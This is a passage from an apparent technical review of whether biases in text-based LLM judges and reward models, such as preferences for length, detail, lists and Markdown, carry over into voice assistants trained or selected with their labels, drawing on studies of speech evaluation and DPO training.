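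Thonet and colleagues measure helpfulness separately, with a text judge that they instruct to ignore style and how well an answer would work as speech. Neither this score nor the one for speech suitability penalises an answer simply for being long. The speech-friendly answers in their training data tend to be longer than the others, partly because words take up more space than symbols, and their preferred method taught the model to write longer answers.

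### Speaking the answer and writing it down again

A second test from Thonet and colleagues uses sound. A small synthesiser, Kyutai Pocket TTS, speaks the answer, and the recogniser Wav2Vec2 transcribes the recording. A program then compares the transcript with the original text. The usual measure is the word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{\text{substitutions} + \text{deletions} + \text{insertions}}{\text{words in the original}}$$

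The character error rate is the same calculation with characters in place of words. If an answer is easy to pronounce, both rates should be low.

A high error rate doesn't always mean that the synthesiser made a mistake. This recogniser writes only in letters, so it can never output "$3.45". Suppose the synthesiser reads "The slice is $3.45" perfectly and the recogniser correctly transcribes it as "the slice is three dollars and forty five cents". Unless the program treats the two forms as equal, it counts one substitution and five insertions against an original of four words, an error rate of 150%. The test then measures whether the text was already in words, and a better synthesiser wouldn't improve the result.

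Thonet and colleagues ran this test on 405 coffee-shop answers and 500 recipes. Their coffee-shop reference answers, written to suit speech, had a word error rate of 26% but a character error rate of 5%. Differences in hyphens and punctuation could explain much of that gap, since one stray mark can make a whole word count as wrong. When the model was given no speech rules, its answers had a word error rate of 52%.

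The researchers used Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the pattern score could replace this slower test. The correlation is 1 if two measures rank the answers in the same order and −1 if they rank them in exactly opposite orders. It should be negative here, because a good answer has a high score and few errors.

| Comparison with the pattern score | Coffee shop | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
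| Character error rate, individual answers | −0.71 | −0.80 |
| Word error rate, individual answers | −0.68 | −0.71 |
| Average results of the five systems | −1.00 | −0.90 |

These correlations are strong, but both measures penalize digits and symbols, so they were likely to agree to some extent whatever a listener would have thought. The last row compares only five systems. The round trip does catch some problems that the patterns miss, such as a word that the voice garbles, and both data-building projects use it for that purpose. The OpenMOSS team discard recordings with a word error rate of 20% or more. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 10%, retry up to twice and then drop the whole dialogue.

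A long answer with clear words passes this test easily. The error rate is a proportion, so a 400-word answer can score as well as a 40-word one.

### Asking people to listen

To check against human judgment, Thonet and colleagues adapted MUSHRA, a standard test of audio quality in which people hear several versions of the same item and rate each on a slider from 0 to 100. One version is a hidden copy of a reference recording, which shows whether the raters are paying attention. Thonet and colleagues used the same synthesiser and voice throughout and varied only the words. The raters heard answers to 20 coffee-shop questions and judged how natural and intelligible each sounded.

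Fourteen people passed the quality checks. The average ratings were:

| Source of the answer | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | 94.7 |
| Model trained with the researchers' preferred method | 68.3 |
| Model trained with DPO | 55.9 |
| Model prompted with the 25 rules | 51.4 |

Across all 80 answers, the correlation between the pattern score and the average human rating was 0.84. This probably overstates how closely the two are related. The instructions told raters that the reference was the best answer and that its hidden copy should get close to 100, and the researchers excluded people who often rated the copy below 80. The reference answers, a quarter of the data, also have nearly perfect pattern scores, so they were bound to be near the top on both measures. Within the answers from each of the three models, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.74. The results are still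 good evidence that, in a coffee shop and with this synthesiser, people dislike the sound of text that the program flags.

The correlation might be weaker with other synthesisers. Pocket TTS is compact, and Thonet and colleagues note that compact synthesisers tend to do little to clean up text before reading it. Listeners would have less reason to mark answers down for symbols if a product reliably read "$3.45" correctly.

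The test also provides little evidence about length. Raters scored how natural and fluent an answer sounded, but they weren't asked whether it was too long, and the instructions told them not to judge which answer was most correct or relevant. They could also replay every clip as often as they liked, which removes one of the main difficulties of listening.

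## Which features do text judges reward, and which of them reach the listener?

Text judges tend to reward detail, lists and Markdown, and some also reward padding. These preferences are much stronger in some judges than in others. Speech removes most Markdown symbols but keeps the extra words, the extra facts and the wording of lists.

### The early evidence

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer the longer of two answers of equal quality. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) credits Saito and colleagues with finding this bias in GPT-4 in 2023. The bias was a problem for AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with reference answers, because developers could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. They fitted a regression that predicts the judge's verdicts partly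 from the difference in length, then removed the length term. The corrected results agreed better with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers.

People's votes can depend on appearance too, so in 2024 the Arena's operators added *style control* to their own ranking. It extends the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big)$$

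Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the ratings of the two models, $\Delta_f$ is the difference between their answers on a feature such as length or number of headings, and $\gamma_f$ is how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The $\beta$ values rank the models after adjusting for differences in style. In the same year, *From Lists to Emojis* by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues reported that preferences for lists, bold type and emojis were common in human labels and in the models that imitate them.

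Newer studies often change one feature of an answer and keep the rest the same, which gives a better idea of how much judges reward that feature.

### Length

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether verbosity bias is still a problem. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with verdicts from human experts. For every judge, the correlation between its verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. They conclude that verbosity bias is now much less of a practical concern, though they used only one set of instructions and don't claim that the result holds for others.

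Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built pairs specially to test for bias. A language model expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their original length without adding new facts, so an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Soumik also compared Markdown with plain prose, using the same content in both. Five judges appear in both studies:

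| Judge | Length correlation on MT-Bench | Bias towards padding | Bias towards Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Llama and the two Gemini models look unbiased on MT-Bench but clearly prefer padding in the controlled pairs. Both results could be right. MT-Bench answers differ in quality as well as length, and a judge's taste for length may show only when little else separates two answers. (The near-zero correlations are slightly odd in any case. If longer answers usually contain more, even a fair judge should pick them a bit more often.)

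Soumik's pairs are probably the better guide to preference training, because developers often sample both answers in a pair from the same model, and those answers are likely to be similar in quality. But 50 pairs is a small sample, and the five judges date from 2024 and 2025. The paper's figures also contradict its summary claim that all the judges prefer concise answers.

### Detail and "information mass"

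Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length affects judges mainly because longer answers carry more information. They split the quality that an evaluator $e$ sees in an answer $z$ to a request $x$ into two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x) \propto D_e(z\mid x) + H_e(z\mid x)$$

- $D_e$ is *desirability*, the probability that the evaluator accepts the answer regardless of its length. It depends on such things as correctness, consistency and toxicity.
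- $H_e$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer. Hu and colleagues measure it as conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the answer remains unpredictable once the request is known. It tends to grow with the number of words.

In one experiment, GPT-4 answered the AlpacaEval requests in several styles and then judged each version against its ordinary answers. One version was the ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information. These answers won less than half the time, so the judge wasn't simply rewarding length.

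They then varied the amount of information by asking GPT-4 for either brief or comprehensive answers. People also compared these versions by reading them:

| Version | Win rate with GPT-4 as judge | Win rate with human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary (the opponent) | 50% by definition | 50% by definition |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% |

Ten widely used reward models all gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest.

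The formula is an assumption, and these tests support it only loosely. An answer that repeats itself twice is strange as well as long, and the judge may have penalized the strangeness. Entropy also doesn't separate useful facts from useless ones. Still, the main idea is plausible, and it matters for speech because volume of information is one of the things listeners marked down in the Amazon survey. More information always helps in the formula, but it seems to help a listener only up to a point and then hurt.

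Human readers judged the concise answers even more harshly than GPT-4 did. So a text judge could predict readers' choices perfectly and still favour answers that contain too much for a listener to take in. For example, the written-style kettle answer ends with a note on citric acid, which is relevant but no use to a listener who already has vinegar.

Dense wording is separate from the number of facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested four reward models and three language-model judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote each answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had gone through the same process. For each feature, three people read each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority view.

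The reward models disagreed with readers on more than half of the jargon pairs and chose the jargon-filled version far more often than readers did. One sample sentence uses "hemodynamic homeostasis" for healthy blood pressure. Reward models also overrated vague answers that make many general claims instead of a few specific ones, which suggests that they reward the appearance of coverage as well as actual information. Listeners hear both the jargon and the vagueness unchanged when a synthetic voice reads the answer aloud.

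### More content or just more words?

One defence of text judges is that they choose long answers because those answers contain more correct content. Soumik's study tests this by comparing the padded pairs with 25 pairs in which one answer was complete and the other was cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases, so they do detect missing content. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 rewarded completeness but not padding, which is consistent with this defence. Llama and the two Gemini models rewarded both.

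Bharadwaj and colleagues' test isolates the effect of length less well. The models preferred the lengthened answers 60.1% of the time, but in the published example the longer version also adds facts. It takes a plain sentence about exercise and mentions jogging, a target of 30 minutes a day and the stress hormone cortisol. A model could prefer that version for those additions rather than for its length.

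Statistical corrections for length can also remove credit for content along with credit for padding. Hu and colleagues found that the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval raised the concise answers' win rate from 16.0% to 35.2%, further from the human figure of 10.8%. The better agreement with Chatbot Arena concerned the ranking of different models, so the two findings are compatible. Their alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length, and its results came within about one percentage point of human readers' choices.

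Neither correction is designed for listeners. One removes the effect of length instead of giving it the weight a listener would. The other, AdapAlpaca, sorts answers into bands 200 words wide, and both kettle answers fall into the shortest band, which includes answers that take up to 80 seconds to speak.

The defence is therefore partly right about text but establishes little about speech. Even if every extra sentence in a long answer is correct, and the judge rewards it only for that reason, a listener may have wanted just the first two sentences.

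### Lists, headings and bold type

The models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred answers rewritten as lists 89.5% of the time. This preference is much stronger than the one for length, but it isn't clearly a mistake about what readers prefer, because the reward models chose lists about as often as people did. In a sample of the human-labelled data used to train those reward models, when only one of two answers had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time.

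A small amount of biased training data can give a reward model a strong preference for formatting. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added a few false labels to otherwise clean training data. In 1.4% of the pairs, the label favoured a list over the same answer without one, and in 0.7% it favoured bold type. A standard reward model trained on this mixture preferred lists 92.5% of the time and bold type 89.0% of the time, where an unbiased model would be near 50%.

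The last column of the table above is the best measure of how much current judges favor headings and bold. Soumik tested Markdown as a package, so the scores don't show how much each element contributes. Two people also compared the versions in 30 of the pairs, to check whether the judges' choices simply reflected what people find readable. On average they chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GPT-4o and 73% to 97% for the other four judges. Two annotators are too few to settle the question, especially since Bharadwaj and colleagues found that readers share the reward models' preference for lists.

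A much larger set of human votes suggests that formatting matters to readers, but not overwhelmingly. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. For each feature they estimated how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of it than its rival:

| Feature | Formatting features only | With length and language added |
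|---|---|---|
| Bold type | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Code blocks | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | Not included | +8.3% |

A 19% increase in the odds would turn an even contest into a 54% chance of winning. These figures describe naturally occurring answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the win rates in controlled pairs. Zilinskas and colleagues also warn that the features tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. For example, the estimate for lists is +16.8% when lists are the only feature in the model. A language model that learns to produce one of these features may well learn the others too, including the extra length.

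Reward models respond to some formatting that listeners should not hear if the software works as intended. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures bias by counting double asterisks and paragraph breaks, among other things.

### Code and formulas

There is less evidence about code blocks and formulas. Soumik's test didn't include code blocks, and the effect in the French votes is small and depends on which other variables the model includes. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) introduces a test in which wrong answers contain LaTeX equations, step headers and structured labels, while correct answers are in plain text. This test would show whether technical presentation outweighs correctness in a judge's decisions, but it wouldn't separate the effect of the equations from that of the headers.

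How speech systems handle formulas is better documented. *MathReader* (2025) reports that a traditional synthesiser given LaTeX speaks the ordinary English and leaves out the parts that contain special symbols. In *Intelligibility of Text-to-Speech Systems for Mathematical Expressions* (2025), Roychowdhury, H.G. and colleagues had language models put formulas into English, then asked people to listen to five speech systems and write down what they heard. The speech was not always intelligible, and for most types of formula it was significantly worse than an expert's reading.

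Part of the difficulty is deciding how to put notation into words. *How Well Can LLMs Verbalize Mathematical Formulas?* (2026) gives the example of *x′*, which may be "x prime" or "the derivative of x" depending on context. Rule-based conversion can garble even plain numbers. In an example from *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a conversion tool turned a dollar amount with six decimal places into a phrase ending "point one dollars twenty five thousand three hundred and seventy five". Using a language model for the conversion fixed many such errors.

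Newer speech models still have trouble reading difficult text aloud. *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (2026) reports a test of difficult English text, including dates, prices, serial numbers and formulas. Its model read 65.7% of the items acceptably, the best overall result among the systems compared.

Products and researchers handle code in several ways. Solace's read-aloud function skips code blocks and tables, according to *Talking to Agents with Voice*. Xie and colleagues use a model to rewrite text for training data, and it replaces any code block of more than three lines with the words "code omitted". Pipecat's *strip_markdown* removes only the formatting marks, so the voice will try to read the code unless the developer sets up a separate rule to skip it.

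### From the page to the ear

Telling the model to avoid Markdown doesn't always keep the symbols out of the speech. Developers in a Vapi support forum thread, *Assistant is saying "asterisk"*, complain that their voice assistant pronounces the symbol even though their prompt forbids Markdown. Vapi's *Strip Asterisks from Transcribed Text with stripAsterisk Formatter* (2025) announces an option that deletes asterisks. Vapi's software also rewrites prices and abbreviations as words by default, according to its *Voice formatting plan*.

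The table below shows what happens to each feature in the written-style kettle answer. That answer has no formula or code, so the last two rows show what would happen if the model had added them.

| Feature | On the page | In the listener's ear | What a judge can reward from the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 105 words when spoken, against 45 in the spoken-style answer | All 42 seconds | All of it |
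| Detail | Seven quantities, advice for hard water and an alternative to vinegar | All of it | All of it |
| Numbered list | Five steps on separate lines | "One", "two" and so on, without the layout | The numbers and the order of the steps |
| Heading | Three hashes and a title | The title as an ordinary sentence, perhaps after "hash hash hash" | The words of the title |
| Bold labels | 24 asterisks around six labels | The labels, perhaps with "asterisk asterisk" on either side | The words of the labels |
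| Formula | The citric acid dose as a LaTeX fraction | The right words, the wrong words or a gap | Whatever the voice said |
| Code block | A script for a smart kettle | The code, "code omitted" or nothing | Whatever the voice said |

Headings, bold labels and list numbers still add words to a spoken answer after their formatting symbols are removed. In the kettle answer, the title, six labels and five step numbers come to 18 words, or about seven seconds of speech. They help a reader find the right step, but a listener hears "Boil" just before an instruction to bring the kettle to the boil. The adaptation rules in *MOSS-Speech* exclude such structured labels, so deleting the asterisks alone wouldn't satisfy them.

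If the software removes Markdown symbols before an answer is spoken, a judge's preference for them doesn't directly harm the listener, though it could still train the model to write in steps with headings and labels. Having the judge score a transcript of the spoken answer removes most of the incentive to add symbols. The incentives for length, detail and enumeration remain, and these are closer to what listeners complain about.

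A text judge's choice can also depend on which speech recogniser produced the transcript. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) gave text judges transcripts of phone calls in which a person booked or changed a flight, and asked them to pick the agent that handled the task better. The accuracy of one judge, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, differed by about 17 percentage points depending on which of two recognisers had produced the transcripts.

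Their study doesn't test preferences for written style, since the judges rated whole conversations and the transcripts had no Markdown, but its results bear indirectly on length. In recorded chats between strangers, choosing the longer transcript identified the more successful conversation 61% of the time, and 83% when one conversation had gone very well and the other badly. In the flight calls, choosing the shorter call matched human raters' view of which agent did the task better 65% of the time. Call length includes the user's turns and any pauses, so it doesn't measure how long-winded the agent was. Still, a judge that favoured length in both settings would disagree with the human raters on most of the flight-call comparisons.

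## Do labels from text judges make voice assistants harder to listen to?

Labels from text judges could make voice assistants harder to listen to, but none of the training projects discussed here shows that they do. Four groups have trained speech models with such labels, and only one reports how much its model speaks before and after training. That model spoke far more after training, apparently for reasons that have little to do with a judge's preference for long answers. None of the four groups reports asking listeners whether the trained model speaks for too long.

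The claim depends on a chain of steps, and the evidence for each is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Text judges favour padding, detail or formatting | Measured, with large differences between judges |
| Their labels on candidate spoken answers carry that preference | Not reported by any of the four groups |
| Training passes a scorer's preferences on to the model | Measured for coherence and predictability, but not separately for length |
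| The trained assistant says more, or speaks in a written style | Measured once, with a figure that mixes length and pace |
| Listeners find the trained assistant harder to follow | Not tested |

### How far could a biased judge push a model?

Suppose a judge picks the long answer in 70% of pairs that are otherwise equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a difference in score of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. DPO's theoretical optimum scales each answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so it multiplies the odds of the long answer over the short one by

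$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ln(0.7/0.3)}{\beta}\right)=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this factor is about 2.3. A model that started with even odds would then give the long answer 70% of the time, as often as the judge picks it. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 4,800, so a model that started with one long answer for every hundred short ones would end up giving 48 long answers for every short one.

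A 70% preference is realistic for some judges. If ties count as half a vote for each side, it is what Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in Soumik's padding test. The same conversion for two other judges gives very different results:

| Judge | Picks the padded answer | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 2.3 | 4,800 |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 0.79 | 0.09 |

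A factor below 1 means that training would make padded answers rarer. With a small $\beta$, then, even a slight preference in either direction could matter a lot. (Soumik's test had only 50 pairs, too few to distinguish 48% from 50%.)

Real training stops well short of these numbers, because the formula assumes a model that has matched the judge's preferences perfectly on every request, and actual runs are brief. Wu and colleagues went through their data once and found that performance could peak about 30% of the way through. *Slamming* (2025), a recipe for training a speech model on one GPU in a day, used DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Half an hour of DPO improved every measure, but spending more of the day on it brought no further gain and could make the model worse. In early tests the model also began to repeat itself, a known side effect of DPO.

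$\beta$ mainly determines where the push on a pair levels off, and a short run may end before that point. Lowering $\beta$ from 2 to 0.1 raises the theoretical factor for the 70% judge from 1.5 to 4,800. When Wu and colleagues trained Moshi at those two settings, their measure of reply length rose from 34.5 words to 54.1. They divided each log-ratio by the answer's length, which changes the exact formula, but $\beta$ clearly had a mild effect.

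Developers also tend to discard pairs of answers with similar scores. Arora and colleagues labeled a reply as preferred only if it scored above 6 out of 10, and as rejected if it scored below 5 or was too repetitive. The gap between the thresholds removes many pairs of nearly equal answers, where a judge's bias toward padding matters most. But it wouldn't remove those pairs if the judge gave long answers several extra points.

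Still, a short run can have a large effect. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words and parts of words), so a 100-token answer becomes 4,800 times as probable if each token becomes about 9% more probable.

### Labels do pass on a scorer's preferences

The best evidence that the choice of scorer matters comes from Lin and colleagues, who trained three copies of the same speech model. They trained one on preference labels from their Mistral 7B judge. For the second, they marked the continuation with the lowest perplexity as preferred, meaning the one most predictable to a language model. They gave the third extra training without preferences.

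| Measure | Original | Extra training only | Perplexity labels | Judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 114.9 | 116.3 | 52.1 | 100.5 |
| Mistral score, 1 to 5 | 1.66 | 1.70 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
| GPT-4o score | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.85 | 2.06 |
| Correct story endings, by topic | 69.7% | 70.7% | 67.7% | 74.2% |

Each trained model improved most on the measure used to choose its labels. Training on labels chosen by perplexity halved the model's perplexity but made it slightly worse at recognising the right ending for a story. Extra training alone changed little, so the labels caused these changes.

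This supports the general mechanism, but the judge's labels did improve the model in some ways. GPT-4o, which had no part in the labelling, also gave the model higher scores, and people in listening tests rated its speech as more meaningful. The model continues audiobook recordings and doesn't answer questions, so it had little opportunity to learn a chatbot's habits. The check for repetition would also have penalised one easy way of filling time.

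### Replies that sound like telephone talk

Arora and colleagues trained a conversational model, which is closer to a voice assistant. The conversations they used came from Switchboard, a collection of about 300 hours of telephone calls between people. The text judge's criteria (coherence, relevance and fit with the dialogue) don't cover length or ease of listening.

The average score from the smaller judge used for testing rose from 6.18 to 6.33 out of 10. The share of replies that scored below 5 fell from 10.2% to 7.1%, and the trained model beat the original in 55.4% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. A measure of repetition fell from 68.3 to 56.5. In a second version, which listens and speaks at the same time, the judge's score rose only slightly, from 5.95 to 6.00.

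Arora and colleagues don't report reply length, but they print five pairs of replies from before and after training. The average length falls from 16 words to 10, and four of the five replies get shorter. When a user talks about going into teaching, the original model's reply rambles about "the ideal teacher" for 16 words, while the trained model's reply is "Yeah, I think that's true." The researchers chose these examples to illustrate improvements and failures, so they don't establish the average change across all replies. But they show that a text judge's labels can push a model towards bland, brief replies, which is the opposite of the usual worry.

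Labels from the text judge may also make the voice sound worse. The researchers ranked systems by how closely the emotion in their speech matched that of the human speaker, with lower ranks being better. Labels for emotion alone improved the rank from 2.29 to 1.98, but adding the text judge's labels and labels for audio quality worsened it to 3.00. The researchers suspect that the text judge's labels led to safe, generic replies with less room for expression. The audio-quality labels could also be responsible, since the researchers added both sets at once.

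### What the judge has to choose from

A judge can reward a numbered list only if one of the candidates contains one. Suppose a model uses a list in a fraction $q$ of its answers to a request and a developer samples $n$ answers independently. The chance of getting at least one answer with a list and one without is

$$1-q^n-(1-q)^n$$

| How often the model uses a list | Both kinds among ten candidates | Both kinds among two candidates |
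|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 97% | 42% |
| 99% | 10% | 2% |

A model trained on telephone calls is near the top row, if it uses lists at all. Phone conversations don't contain Markdown, so Arora and colleagues' candidates probably gave the judge almost none to reward. A model built on a text assistant may be near the middle row, where the judge regularly chooses between answers with and without lists. If the model nearly always uses lists, the judge rarely has that choice, but the answers are already unsuited to being spoken.

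The theoretical optimum leads to the same conclusion, because DPO multiplies the probabilities the model starts with. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of adding a heading, even a factor of 4,800 raises it only to about 0.5%. Telephone remarks already vary in length, however, so a judge could favour the longer ones. The candidate pool therefore protects a conversational model from Markdown much better than from verbosity.

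New habits can enter the pool of candidate answers in two ways. Developers can take answers from elsewhere, as Ge and colleagues did when they converted rated chatbot answers into speech. They can also train the model online, so that it writes new candidates as it learns. If a judge makes lists more common, later rounds contain more of them, and the judge gets more chances to reward them.

*Voxtral* (2025) describes two Mistral AI models that take in speech and answer in text, which a developer can send to a synthesiser. Both started from text models, Ministral 3B and Mistral Small 3.1. During online DPO, the current model writes two answers to each request. Mistral then replaces the user's audio with a transcript and has a text-based reward model rank the answers. Mistral says this reward model captures style as well as meaning, and that both carry over to Voxtral's answers.

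If text labels encourage written style anywhere, this is a likely place. The developers evaluated the results with a text judge, whose instructions ask for answers that are correct, helpful, clear, engaging and informative:

| Model and stage | Answers judged correct and helpful | Quality grade, 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mini, before preference training | 83.5% | 3.92 |
| Mini, after ordinary DPO | 84.9% | 3.92 |
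| Mini, after online DPO | 85.6% | 4.08 |
| Small, before preference training | 86.6% | 4.16 |
| Small, after ordinary DPO | 87.3% | 4.19 |
| Small, after online DPO | 88.3% | 4.38 |

These gains could reflect better answers, more elaborate ones or both. *Voxtral* doesn't report word counts or how often the models used lists or headings at each stage. The models answer in text, so some users will read the answers on a screen, where a list may be what they want.

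### A model that began to talk more

Of the four groups, only Wu and colleagues report something like length. Their "replay length" is the number of words Moshi produces before it has output 20 padding tokens, the placeholders that fill its text stream when it has no new word to say. This number rises when replies get longer, but also when words come faster with fewer gaps, and the researchers discuss it partly as a measure of tempo.

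They trained separate copies of Moshi on different kinds of preference pairs:

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Replay length | Factual questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 20.8 | 36.1% |
| Content problems only | 30,045 | 26.5 | 36.7% |
| Moshi interrupted the user | 16,177 | 26.1 | 37.2% |
| Moshi stayed silent | 72,223 | 88.5 | 39.4% |
| All kinds | 154,301 | 81.2 | 39.8% |
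| Final mix, with fewer silent cases | 93,490 | 51.4 | 39.2% |

The big increase came from the pairs about silence, in which the rejected example is Moshi saying nothing and the preferred one is Moshi answering. A model trained on such pairs will learn to talk more whether the labels come from a text judge, a human listener or a simple timer. The researchers detected timing problems partly with a program, because language models don't judge timestamps reliably.

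A text judge's opinion of the wording matters most in the pairs about content, which added only about six words. The pairs about interruptions added almost as many words with about half the examples. There is no sign here that judging content made Moshi especially long-winded, though a larger set of content pairs might have had a stronger effect.

These labels also don't simply test a text judge's own preferences, because Mistral Large 2 wrote the preferred replies under instructions to keep them "short, natural, conversational and very informal", avoid parentheses and brackets, and make them easy to say aloud. Wu and colleagues designed the prompts this way because they knew that existing preference data often favours long answers, bullet lists and code.

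The training algorithm and the model's voice affected replay length more than the content labels did. With the same final mix of pairs, standard DPO gave a replay length of 24.1, while the version that divides by length gave 51.4. Training a model with a slightly different voice on this mix raised its replay length from 19.3 to 91.3. The researchers suggest that the mismatch between that voice and the one in the training audio may have disrupted learning. Someone who saw only the before-and-after figures might blame the judge for a change caused by the algorithm or the voice.

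For conversations with people, the researchers adjusted how often the trained models produced padding, based on their own impressions from talking to the models. They chose a higher setting for the more talkative voice, presumably to slow it down. In a sample conversation about a trip to Australia, none of the trained Moshi's utterances lasts more than six seconds.

The human evaluation can't show whether the model became tiring to listen to, because the raters only read transcripts of conversations other people had with it. They also weren't asked whether answers were too long, and the lowest score on the engagement scale was for very brief answers with no follow-up. The trained model did better on coherence, engagement and helpfulness in conversations of about 30 seconds, but the results were mixed in longer ones.

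### Choosing a model by its score

A text judge can influence an assistant even if nobody trains on its labels. Developers usually produce several versions of a model and use test scores to help decide which one to release. *VoiceBench* (2024), Chen, Yue and colleagues' benchmark for voice assistants, scores the text of answers. If the judge in such a test gives lists higher scores, a version that uses more of them has an advantage over an otherwise equal version.

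*Voxtral* adapts the questions in written benchmarks to speech, but not the answers. The developers had a language model rewrite the questions for a synthesiser by spelling out numbers, removing Markdown, flattening nested lists and splitting sentences longer than 250 characters. The answers didn't need these changes to be scored, because the model being tested produces text. An answer could therefore break all the rules for the questions and still get full marks.

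Simple tests of factual accuracy can also favour talkative models. Across the original Moshi and the seven mixes of training pairs that Wu and colleagues tested, replay length and accuracy have a rank correlation of about 0.86, probably because a model that often stays silent misses questions it could have answered. The mixes overlap, so the eight results aren't independent. Still, a developer who went by accuracy alone would have picked the version with a replay length of 81.2.

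Wu and colleagues chose the mix with a replay length of 51.4 and gave up 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, partly to keep the conversation natural. They also talked to their models to look for problems that didn't show up in the scores. Mistral released the online-DPO version of Voxtral Mini after both testing and informal inspection. For Voxtral Small, online DPO had made speech recognition slightly worse, so Mistral kept the version from before preference training as the default, even though it had the lowest text-judge score of the three.

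Choosing between versions by benchmark score can therefore also make voice assistants harder to listen to, though probably less than training does. Developers can only choose among versions that already exist, and they have other reasons for their choices. The benchmark's effect matters most when the versions score similarly. Voxtral Mini's total gain on the first measure was about two percentage points, and repeated judgments of the same answers varied by about that much or more. With differences that small, a judge's modest preference for tidy formatting could determine which version scores higher.

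### Was the written style there already?

The main alternative explanation is that voice assistants get their written style from the text models inside them. In late 2024, Ji and colleagues described research on preference training for spoken dialogue models as "virtually absent", but listeners in the Amazon survey had already found answers from GPT-4, a text chatbot, too long.

*Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also assumes that the model already has a written style. It describes connecting speech to a language model, then using DPO to adapt the model's "written-style outputs" to conversation. The researchers scored several answers to each request for suitability as speech and kept the request only if the best answer reached at least 90 points. An answer counted as rejected only if the best one scored more than 1.5 times as high,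 so a best answer with 90 points could be paired only with an answer below 60. DPO can counter written style here because the scores reward suitability for speech.

A voice model can also inherit written style from example answers, before any preference training. To train Voxtral on spoken requests, its developers took existing written conversations, converted the user's messages to synthetic speech, and trained the model to give the original written answers. They also extracted real spoken questions from recordings and had Mistral Large write the answers. This process would pass on any lists or headings in those answers, even without a biased judge.

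But a voice assistant built on a text model can still avoid a written style. Moshi's main component began as a text language model, and so did the model that Arora and colleagues used. Both produce short, conversational replies after extensive training on speech. A voice assistant seems most likely to inherit a written style when developers add speech to a finished text assistant and do little to change how it answers.

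The two explanations also overlap. A text assistant usually goes through preference training before anyone gives it a voice, and the labels for that training come from people or models that read its answers. If those labels made it wordier, the voice assistant inherits the effect of text judging from an earlier stage. In a cascade there may be no later stage, because the same text model serves both readers and listeners. Tracing the voice product's style to the text model then leaves open why the text model had that style.

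### A comparison that would isolate the labels

If a model's style were entirely inherited, its answers would have about the same length and amount of formatting before and after preference training. Mistral could check this for Voxtral by counting words, lists and headings at each stage. Outsiders can't easily make this comparison with the models that *Voxtral* announces, because the released Mini has been through online DPO and the released Small hasn't.

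A before-and-after count would still mix the effect of the labels with other effects of training. A better experiment would start with one model and one set of candidate answers, and vary only who labels them:

| Version | Source of the labels | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | Style that was already there |
| Control | Random choices | Changes caused by the training method itself |
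| Text-judge version | A language model that reads the answers | The effect of ordinary text labels |
| Reader version | People who read the answers | Whether the problem is reading or the use of an AI judge |
| Listener version | People who hear the answers once | The effect of judging by ear |

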